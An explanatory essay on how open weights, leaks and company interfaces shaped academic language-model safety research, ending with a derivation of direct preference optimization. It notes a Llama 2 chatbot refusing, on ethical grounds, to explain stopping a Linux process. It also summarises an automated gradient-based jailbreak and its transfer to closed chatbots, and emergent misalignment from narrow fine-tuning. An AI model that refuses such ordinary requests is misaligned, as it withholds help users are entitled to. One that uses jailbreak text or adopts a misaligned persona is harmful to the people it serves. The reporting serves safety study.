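Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) and promised to decide each application individually. It argued that restricted access had kept researchers from understanding how language models work and from making them more robust. On March 3, about a week after applications opened, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Anyone could then get the files, regardless of the licence.

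In June two American senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta to complain about its "seemingly minimal" protections. In the letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they conceded that a full model allows research and testing that are harder with closed systems such as GPT-4. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved for access. Without that number, it is hard to judge how much the leak widened academic access.

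LLaMA was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. The programmer Simon Willison called this its biggest weakness in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. Ten days after the leak, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) showed in *Alpaca* how cheaply it could be fixed. They started from 175 instructions written by people and paid less than $500 to have an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 52,000 more with answers. They then trained the smallest LLaMA to imitate the answers, which took three hours on eight A100s and would cost under $100 from most cloud companies. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and those of OpenAI's model 89 times. The result surprised the team, which warned that its test was small and not very diverse.

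Students and professors from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and two other universities followed with LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). They trained LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted on a sharing website. Training the larger version took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300. GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code.

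These prices leave out pretraining. LMSYS put Meta's pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA at 82,000 GPU-hours, or about 14 months on a machine with eight GPUs. Stanford's training run for Alpaca used 24 GPU-hours, so Meta had done more than 99.9% of the computing behind Alpaca. Universities could afford to work on chatbots because Meta had paid for pretraining and then released the model.

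With Llama 2, Meta added chat versions trained on human preferences and on data written specifically for safety. Touvron, Martin and colleagues described that training at length in *Llama 2* (2023) and wrote that other companies' undocumented tuning was limiting progress in alignment research. This argument also suited Meta, which competed with those companies. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it hadn't had time to finish red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

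*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reported that its model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark tested. Hugging Face soon built Zephyr, a preference-tuned chatbot, on top of the model. Mistral's own chat version owed much of its caution to an optional set of recommended instructions, with which it declined all 175 unsafe requests in a test. It still explained how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, while a Llama 2 chatbot with Meta's instructions refused on ethical grounds. Researchers could therefore compare a model that refused too readily with a more permissive one of similar ability, and examine the internals of both.

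### What a downloaded model allows

Outputs alone are enough to show that a model fails. Weights allow several further kinds of study:

- Researchers can calculate gradients, which give the direction and rate at which an output would change if they slightly altered the input or a parameter. Goodfellow's altered panda depended on a gradient.
- They can record internal activations, the values inside the network as it processes a text, and can change them to see what happens.
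- They can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, on any data they like. Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models, but they can refuse the data.
- They can keep a fixed version for years, while a company may change or withdraw the model behind its interface.
- They can repeat an experiment almost exactly, and another laboratory with the same file and settings can check the result.

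A model's weights don't show what it learned from or when. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Pythia* by releasing 16 models trained on public text in the same order, with 154 saved stages of training for each. The other popular model families had between 1 and 30. Researchers could therefore rerun part of training with one change. In one experiment, the team repeated the last 7% or 21% of training after making most of the gendered pronouns in the text feminine, and the models scored lower on a test of gender bias. In another, they found that a passage's position in the training data made no difference to whether a model memorised it. Neither experiment would have been possible through an interface or with LLaMA, which Meta released only in its finished form.

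### An attack that needed gradients

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023), from Zico Kolter's group, is the clearest case of a safety study that depended on these releases. It presented an automated way to find text that makes a chatbot comply when added to a request the chatbot should refuse. People had already been writing jailbreaks by hand, but earlier attempts to find them automatically had mostly failed. The method needed gradients, which can be computed only with access to a model's weights, and the team got them from both sizes of Vicuna and from Guanaco, all derived from LLaMA.

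The paper came out five months after LLaMA, four after Vicuna and three after the Pythia paper. The team also tested its results on the chat version of Llama 2, which was less than a month old. These lags are short for research that has to wait for a suitable model, but one prominent paper is not enough to show how quickly the rest of the field responded.

The attack got Vicuna to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. On a stricter measure, which required the model to output an exact string, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 25% for the best earlier automatic method and zero for two others. Zou and colleagues then tried the same text on closed models, which they could access only through the public interface.

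| Model | Access | Highest reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Weights | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Interface | 84% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | Interface | 66% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Interface | 2.1% |

The open models were therefore good stand-ins for OpenAI's models and poor ones for Anthropic's. Zou and colleagues suggested that this was because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and may have acquired some of its weaknesses. If they are right, the attack transferred so well partly because academics could develop it on an imitation of ChatGPT, and results from an open model would be much weaker evidence about a system it wasn't copied from. The success rates apply to the 2023 versions of these products. The team sent its preliminary results to all the companies before publishing.

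The best defences for image classifiers are slow, make the classifier worse on ordinary pictures and stop only narrowly defined attacks, so hardly anyone uses them. Zou and colleagues warned that defences for chatbots might have the same problems, and thought developers should consider alternatives to repairing models after pretraining.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning also led to the widely discussed discovery of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025 by training models to write insecure code without warning the user. The effect was strongest in a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and an open one, a version of Alibaba's Qwen built for programming. The discovery did not strictly require open weights, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o as a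 service.

Explaining emergent misalignment required access to a model's internals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect in other settings, including in models that had never had safety training, and traced it to features, which are patterns of internal activity associated with a recognisable theme. Strengthening a "toxic persona" feature made models more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. A little further training on harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment, could reverse the misalignment.

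Later studies made the explanation more convincing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn compared four open-weight models before and after training that misaligned them. The training had strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreaks, and weakened ones related to safety and to being an assistant. By adjusting single features, the team could make an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model's rate of misbehavior close to what it was before the training. They then searched a million web documents from a public pretraining collection for text linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This search required public training data as well as model weights.

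A pattern that researchers find in a misaligned model might be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this objection by extracting the persona pattern before any misaligned version of the model exists and testing it against random patterns of the same size. It also cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which separately trained models developed nearly the same internal direction.

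*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also compared three versions of a model, one trained on medicine, one on finance and one on sport. Each version answered 168 prompts from outside these subjects, eight times each, and gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time respectively. A second test measured how much training had raised the likelihood of a fixed misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. For each version, the misaligned answer became relatively more likely in nine of ten held-out pairs. All of these misaligned answers came from the medical version, which might have inflated its result, but the average shift was almost identical in the other two. That makes a shared cause more plausible, although ten pairs is a small test.

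### Why earlier open models had less effect

Researchers could download language models long before LLaMA. By the end of 2019, OpenAI had released GPT-2 in sizes up to 1.5 billion parameters, and EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021. Two much larger models followed in 2022: Meta's OPT, with up to 175 billion parameters, and BLOOM, from an international group of researchers, with 176 billion. The steepest rise in language-model safety papers came only between 2023 and 2024, which suggests that access to weights was not enough to turn academics toward the subject.

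LLaMA was much better for its size than earlier open models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single GPU and beat GPT-3, which is more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks. They said that no existing open model, including OPT and BLOOM, could compete with the best closed models of 2022. LLaMA's lower memory requirements made the difference larger in practice. By the usual estimates, the largest version of OPT needs 350 GB to run and 2,800 GB for ordinary retraining, which exceeds the combined memory of four of the Center for AI Safety's eight-GPU machines. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA needs about 26 GB to run and 208 GB to retrain, so one of those machines can do either.

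Jailbreak studies need a model that refuses requests, and the chat-tuned descendants provided one. A base model will continue almost any text, so it has no safeguards to defeat. The senators' letter gives an example in which ChatGPT declined to write a note as someone's son asking for money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it. Gradients for GPT-2 had been available for years, but they were of little use for studying refusals.

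Meta had already tuned a version of OPT to follow instructions, but Taori and colleagues wrote in March 2023 that academics had no easily accessible model close in ability to text-davinci-003, and that this had made research on instruction-following models difficult. They had some reason to stress the gap, since they were explaining their own project. Their account still deserves more weight than one written years later, because they gave it before anyone knew that papers on language-model safety would multiply.

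But LLaMA and its descendants did not affect the field independently of ChatGPT. Stanford bought Alpaca's training data from OpenAI, and Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Neither could have existed in the same form without both a downloadable base model and a closed chatbot to imitate. ChatGPT also gave people a reason to care how such models fail. There may be no good way to say what share of the shift each caused, because their effects depended on each other.

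The paper counts allow a rough test of the stronger claim that open weights were the main cause. If they were, the topics that most need weights should have grown most as a share of safety papers. Interpretability nearly always needs weights, yet its share fell in Silva's count. The share for attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluation more than tripled, and much of that work needs only an interface. The test is far from conclusive, because Silva found so few papers from 2020, interpretability researchers already had GPT-2 to study, and alignment training usually needs weights too. The result fits better with the view that ChatGPT prompted much of the interest and open weights determined which questions academics could pursue.

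### Open models and the best closed ones

Academics who study open models hope to learn about the closed ones that most people use. How far they can depends partly on the difference in ability. In July 2023 Touvron and colleagues compared the largest Llama 2 with OpenAI's models on several tests, with these scores:

| Test | Llama 2 (70 billion) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
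| School mathematics | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| Programming | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

On the first two tests, Llama 2 had nearly caught up with the model family behind the original ChatGPT, about eight months after ChatGPT's release. It remained well behind in programming, and GPT-4 was far ahead on every test. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the leading models. By then, the choice of open-weight models had widened to include Qwen, the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A delay of several months matters little to someone studying how refusals work, but more to someone studying dangerous abilities that appear first in the strongest systems.

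Findings on small models also don't always hold for larger ones. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models answer more accurately when the relevant terms occur more often in their training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, this relationship appeared about 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent in the smaller models, so a laboratory that could only afford to study the 1-billion-parameter model would have concluded that frequency hardly mattered.

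Bengio and colleagues report that model improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. A base model from 2023 had none of this, so it may be a poor guide to a leading system of 2026 even on questions where size makes no difference.

Emergent misalignment is a relatively encouraging case, since the behaviour has appeared in both GPT-4o and much smaller open models. The internal explanation is harder to extend, because academics can look for a persona feature in any model they can download but have to rely on the companies to look in the strongest closed systems.

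## Research through a company's interface alone

Companies have kept the weights of most of the strongest language models private, so academics usually have to study those models through an interface. This work needs no hardware, and a small study costs little. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) found 212 papers that had tested the models behind ChatGPT between its release in November 2022 and early October 2023. Cheap access can't fully explain the number of papers, because OpenAI had offered GPT-3 through an interface since 2020.

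Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined 66 safety papers published since 2020 to see how researchers had accessed the models they studied.

| How researchers reached the model | Interpretability papers | Alignment papers | Evaluation papers | Robustness papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own organisation built it | 14 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 32 |
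| Open model | 9 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 22 |
| Interface | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| A combination | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Academics wrote 18 of these papers. Ten used open models, five used an interface, two combined methods and one used a model its authors had built. The sample ends in April 2023, a month after OpenAI let outside developers use ChatGPT's models in their programs, so it probably understates how much research academics later did through interfaces.

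Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Some thought plenty of easy questions about how models behave could still be studied with only prompts and answers, although a doctoral student said that statistically reliable results could be expensive without free credits from OpenAI. Seven, all mainly academics, said that access often decided whether they pursued a project. One had wanted to study how a model keeps track of words that a user has replaced with *x* and *y*. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models whose internals the researcher could examine struggled with it. The sample is small, but the interviews are fairly direct evidence that access affected what academics studied.

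### Models that disappear or change

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, a version of GPT-3 for programming, three days later. The AI Snake Oil newsletter post *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 preprints with "Codex" in their abstracts. Some of these may not have used it in experiments, but the search also missed papers published elsewhere. OpenAI advised users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo and said this would improve their programming results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. But a better model doesn't help researchers check an old result. If they can't reproduce the result on the new model, the original paper may have been wrong or the two models may differ.

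After complaints, OpenAI promised to keep Codex available to researchers, but they had to apply, the company chose who qualified, and access would last only "for a limited period of time". OpenAI kept dated versions of its newer models for only three months, as AI Snake Oil pointed out, and peer review of a paper could easily take longer.

Companies also update models that are already on sale. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were. The table gives the share of correct answers.

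| Model and prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, not told to | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to think step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, not told to | 50.5% | 60.4% |

GPT-4's arithmetic score fell sharply between its March and June versions, apparently because its behaviour changed. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which guarantees a score close to 50% on a test where half the numbers are prime. When told to think step by step, it gave answers that averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March, and left out the steps that had made the March version accurate. This doesn't prove a loss of ability, since a different prompt might have got the June version to reason again.

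That distinction is less reassuring for safety research, which often measures behaviour itself. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions between March and June, so the results of a refusal study would have depended on the month. Chen and colleagues could at least compare two dated versions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The same paper adds that none of these studies states how small a change it could reliably detect. Large changes are easier to trust, because when Chen's team repeated its questions, the same version gave a different answer only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

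### Leaked tests and missing information

A model's test score is unreliable if the model has already trained on the questions. Of the 212 papers that Balloccu and colleagues reviewed, 90 had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on whatever people typed. Together, these papers exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets. The policy excluded text sent through the programming interface, but most of the leaks came before that interface opened in March 2023. After that, researchers could have avoided the problem by switching to it, but some kept using the website for months, often because it was free.

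The total is a rough estimate. When a paper didn't specify how much of a dataset it had used, the team usually assumed all of it, but when several papers used the same dataset, the team counted only the largest leak. Exposure also doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the examples. A model trained on a published safety test may learn to refuse the exact requests in it while still complying with similar ones, and outsiders have little means of checking whether this has happened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 companies disclosed how far their training data overlapped with the tests they reported.

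Missing details about training can also undermine explanations of a model's behaviour. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who based hypotheses about a model's behaviour on the assumption that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. After publishing, the researcher learned from several credible sources that OpenAI had not.

Interfaces often withhold part of the output too. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. These probabilities show how close a model came to complying with a request it refused. Suppose an attack raises the chance that an answer begins with "Sure" from 0.1% to 1%. Researchers who can see the probabilities know immediately that the attack is having an effect. Otherwise, they have to repeat the request and count the answers that begin with "Sure". After *N* attempts, the estimate of a probability *p* has a typical relative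 error of √((1 − *p*)/(*pN*)), so measuring a probability of 0.1% to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 attempts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early 2024 OpenAI provided probabilities for the five most likely tokens. Early in an attack, the token a researcher needs to track may not be among them.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies can hide that as well. OpenAI gave users of its o1 model a summary of the reasoning, while anyone who runs the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 can read the full text. A summary is weak evidence of whether a model's written reasoning matches its answer.

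### Terms of use

Testing a chatbot's safeguards usually breaks its terms of use. Longpre and colleagues, most of them university researchers, found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests, and could close a researcher's account or sue. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They described one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator plagiarised existing work. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details of the others to protect the people involved, so it is hard to judge how often this happened to safety researchers. They also said OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

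The fear of losing an account may have had more effect than the suspensions themselves. Researchers told the group that not knowing the consequences gave them a reason to study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones. The group did not hear from anyone the rules had deterred entirely. It also observed that Meta's Llama models were popular for this work partly because researchers could attack them on their own machines without a company suspending their accounts. Open-weight models therefore offered academics legal and practical safety as well as access to the models' internals.

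Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal charges. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety, though the scope of that protection remained unclear. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for conventional security research, but kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

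### Whether outputs are enough

An audit is a structured evaluation that looks for risks in a system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them see only the system's outputs. One harmful answer proves that a model can fail, but no practical number of harmless answers can rule out failure on the many inputs left untested.

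Their example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for a pattern. With access to the internals, the auditor can also train a classifier to detect a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be using that information. The failure would be stronger evidence than a set of balanced answers, but not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

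Casper and colleagues give other reasons. An interface can hide whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Further training can reveal a dangerous ability that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Some of the best attacks on closed models began as attacks on open ones. For example, Zou and colleagues developed attack text on Vicuna and then used it on GPT-4.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because outputs are evidence about the system as people use it, the same test works whatever is inside the system, and this access carries fewer risks than deeper kinds. It mostly agrees with the paper from Casper's group, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. The case for deeper access is strongest for attacks and further training, where the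 methods already work, and weaker for interpretability, which Casper's group itself calls imperfect. Three members of the group worked at Apollo Research, which tests models and would benefit from deeper access. The case for deeper access also applies less to ordinary research than to audits, because academics can publish something useful about a model without certifying it as safe.

Structured access is a middle course, in which outsiders can do more than read outputs while the company keeps control of the model. Bucknall and Trager proposed a special interface for trusted researchers that would provide:

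- clear information about each model and how the company trained it;
- token probabilities and a choice of methods for selecting tokens;
- stable versions that remain available after newer ones appear;
- further training of the model;
- sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

This would fix several of the problems above, but it wouldn't allow most interpretability research. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any calculation on a model's internals, either through an interface that prevents them from copying the parameters or in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors visit nuclear sites. Such an interface is difficult to design because an outsider could use some internal values to reconstruct the parameters.

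Access programmes also need someone to decide which researchers to admit. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's programmes, and suggested that universities or the NAIRR programme approve researchers instead. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also asked policymakers to create a programme in which an independent body controls access.

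### The companies' reasons

Companies restrict access for security, to prevent misuse and to protect trade secrets. A stolen model could help a competitor, and criminals could remove its safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper from the British defence and security institute RUSI, adds that adversaries might tamper with a model or turn it into a weapon. Wan and colleagues attribute secrecy to copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from describing their training data, and to heavy spending on computing, which makes details about it commercially valuable.

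These are good reasons to protect weights, but much less convincing reasons for not telling researchers when a model has changed, or for withdrawing one at three days' notice. Keeping old versions running takes money and computing power, but it reveals few of a company's secrets.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The team replaced 55 questions, changed 36 and kept 9, and made several stricter. It also added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, and gathered the information itself for six companies that didn't submit reports. Most companies in both editions still scored lower in 2025, including OpenAI by 14 points and Meta by 29, and some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Transparency probably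 declined, but by less than 18 points.

Five of the 13 companies (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) disclosed that they gave outside researchers free credits. Six had no published system for naming and retiring versions, so the problem that Codex users had in 2023 could easily recur. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat their capability tests. IBM's overall score of 95 suggests that secrecy is partly a choice, although its model was less commercially sensitive than the leading ones.

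Formal access for outside testers is also developing. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give evaluators adequate resources. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides evaluators' needs into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Programmes for academics more generally, such as OpenAI's 2026 fellowship, still tend to provide credits rather than access to model internals.

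Companies also limited some of their 2026 models and capabilities to selected organisations, and a university that isn't selected can't study a restricted model even through its interface. Companies seldom say who receives special access, so it is hard to tell whether universities were among those selected. In the 2025 index, only Amazon and IBM reported how many users with such access came from academia, industry, non-profits and governments.

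## Direct preference optimization and the cost of alignment research

Preference training changes a model's parameters, so academics who want to study it usually need an open-weight model. They also need a training method they can afford. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a cheaper method in May 2023, three months after Meta released LLaMA. The whole team worked at Stanford.

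Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the separate reward model and reinforcement learning of standard RLHF with one formula, applied to a fixed list of the same kind of comparisons. Standard RLHF, which grew out of Christiano's 2017 work on robots and Atari games, does its reinforcement learning with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

### From comparisons to a loss

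Both methods usually start from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt has a hidden score, or reward, *r*(*y*). The probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is then

P(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / [exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))] = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change nothing. In RLHF, the reward model learns the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable.

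The next step is to say what the language model should do with those scores. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and π₀(*y*) the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before preference training. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the answers the language model generates. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more, and β sets the weight of this penalty. It is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to the ones people compared. Without the penalty, the language model could drift toward strange answers that the reward model overrates, or give the same high-scoring answer every time.

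This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, some algebra turns the objective into

β log *Z* − β × KL(π, π\*), where π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

*Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in π\* add up to 1. *Z* doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. The best model's probabilities are therefore the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.3 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e³, or about 20, times what it was in the reference model.

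Nobody can calculate *Z* in practice, because it covers every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

*r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*.

Every language model therefore implies a reward for each answer, relative to its reference. When this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, the term with *Z* is the same for both answers and cancels. Writing π for the model in training, what remains is

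P(*a* over *b*) = σ(β log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) − β log(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*))).

The DPO loss, which training tries to lower, is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs in which people preferred *a* to *b*. Computing it requires running the two models on the existing answers, but not generating new ones. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can.

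Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, log(π/π₀) is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the preferred answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to give the other.

- The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3.
- The modelled preference probability is σ(0.3), or about 0.574.
- The loss is −log(0.574), or about 0.554.

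Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, with a strength proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong choice, here 0.426. If the model had the pair the wrong way round, that probability would be 0.574 and the update would be stronger. The Stanford team found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a model degenerate.

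### What the method saves

PPO normally keeps four models in memory: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. DPO keeps only the first two. The table is based on models with 7 billion parameters each, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter.

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models in memory | 4 | 2 |
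| Weights alone | About 56 GB | About 28 GB |
| Models in training | 2 | 1 |
| With gradients and optimizer states | About 252 GB | About 126 GB |
| Writes new answers during training | Yes | No |

The fourth row uses the common estimate of 16 bytes per parameter for training and leaves out working space. Both methods fit in the 640 GB of memory on one of the Center for AI Safety's eight-GPU machines. At this model size, the memory saving matters most to a group with two or three GPUs.

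The saving in time is larger. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models with both methods on Google's chips. DPO took 9 hours, while PPO took three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. The runs used either 128 or 256 chips, so the times may not be exactly comparable. Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Larger batches cut one PPO run from 60 hours to 12 and lowered its average benchmark score only from 61.7 to 61.1, so part of the difference in time comes from how carefully people run PPO.

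PPO also takes skill to use well. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that a basic version of PPO lowered a 34-billion-parameter programming model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. With three adjustments, including a much larger batch, PPO raised the rate to 44.4%. A small laboratory that stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that PPO didn't work.

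### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with at most about 6 billion parameters. In the first, they trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the comparisons and measured success, so they knew the true reward. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO could use the true reward.

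The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

The third task, answering questions from a set of 170,000 dialogues released by Anthropic, gives weaker evidence against PPO. The team tried a model that someone else had trained with PPO, but couldn't get better answers from it than from Pythia-2.8B, the base model that the DPO version started from. So they compared DPO with generating 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, and the two methods performed about equally well. PPO later proved so sensitive to its settings that some of DPO's early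 lead may have come from weak PPO baselines.

### Public data and models

DPO made preference training cheaper, but it still needed data comparing models' answers. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) called data the first obstacle to preference training outside the large companies, because human judgments cost so much. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University, collected 63,967 prompts, gave each to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, and had GPT-4 rather than people rate the 255,864 answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They trained their own chatbot on this data with PPO, but the dataset became best known through its use with DPO.

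Hugging Face used direct preference optimization in October 2023 to train Zephyr, a chatbot based on Mistral 7B. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) treated the highest-rated of four answers to each prompt as preferred and one of the other three, chosen at random, as rejected. Training typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs and used no human labels. GPT-4 gave Zephyr 7.34 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 chatbot, which was ten times larger and trained on a great deal of human feedback. Zephyr was much worse than the leading closed models at mathematics and programming.

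A smaller experiment isolated DPO's contribution. The model scored 6.64 after it was trained to imitate example conversations. Training it further to imitate the best UltraFeedback answers lowered the score to 6.19, while DPO on the same data raised it to 7.00. A model trained with DPO but without the first round of imitation scored only 4.76, so DPO depends on a model that can already hold a conversation.

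In November, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington applied the same method to larger models, called Tülu 2, in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. DPO training for the largest, which had 70 billion parameters, took about seven days on 512 of Google's processor cores. GPT-4 rated this model's answers higher than those of an older OpenAI model 95.1% of the time, up from 86.6% before DPO. But the model's score on a multilingual test fell from 53.6 to 35.8, and its average over seven tests fell slightly.

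Nazneen Rajani co-wrote the Zephyr paper, and Iz Beltagy co-wrote the Tülu 2 paper. Both are among the language researchers in Quanta's oral history.

### Objections to the method

One objection is that DPO fits the recorded preferences too closely. Widening the margin between the preferred and rejected answers always lowers its loss, which is 0.554 at a margin of 0.3 and about 0.049 at a margin of 3. Many datasets record only one judgment per pair, so an answer that 60% of people would choose can appear to be unanimously preferred. The Bradley-Terry model can represent a unanimous preference only with an infinite difference in reward, which no penalty for moving away from the reference model can outweigh.

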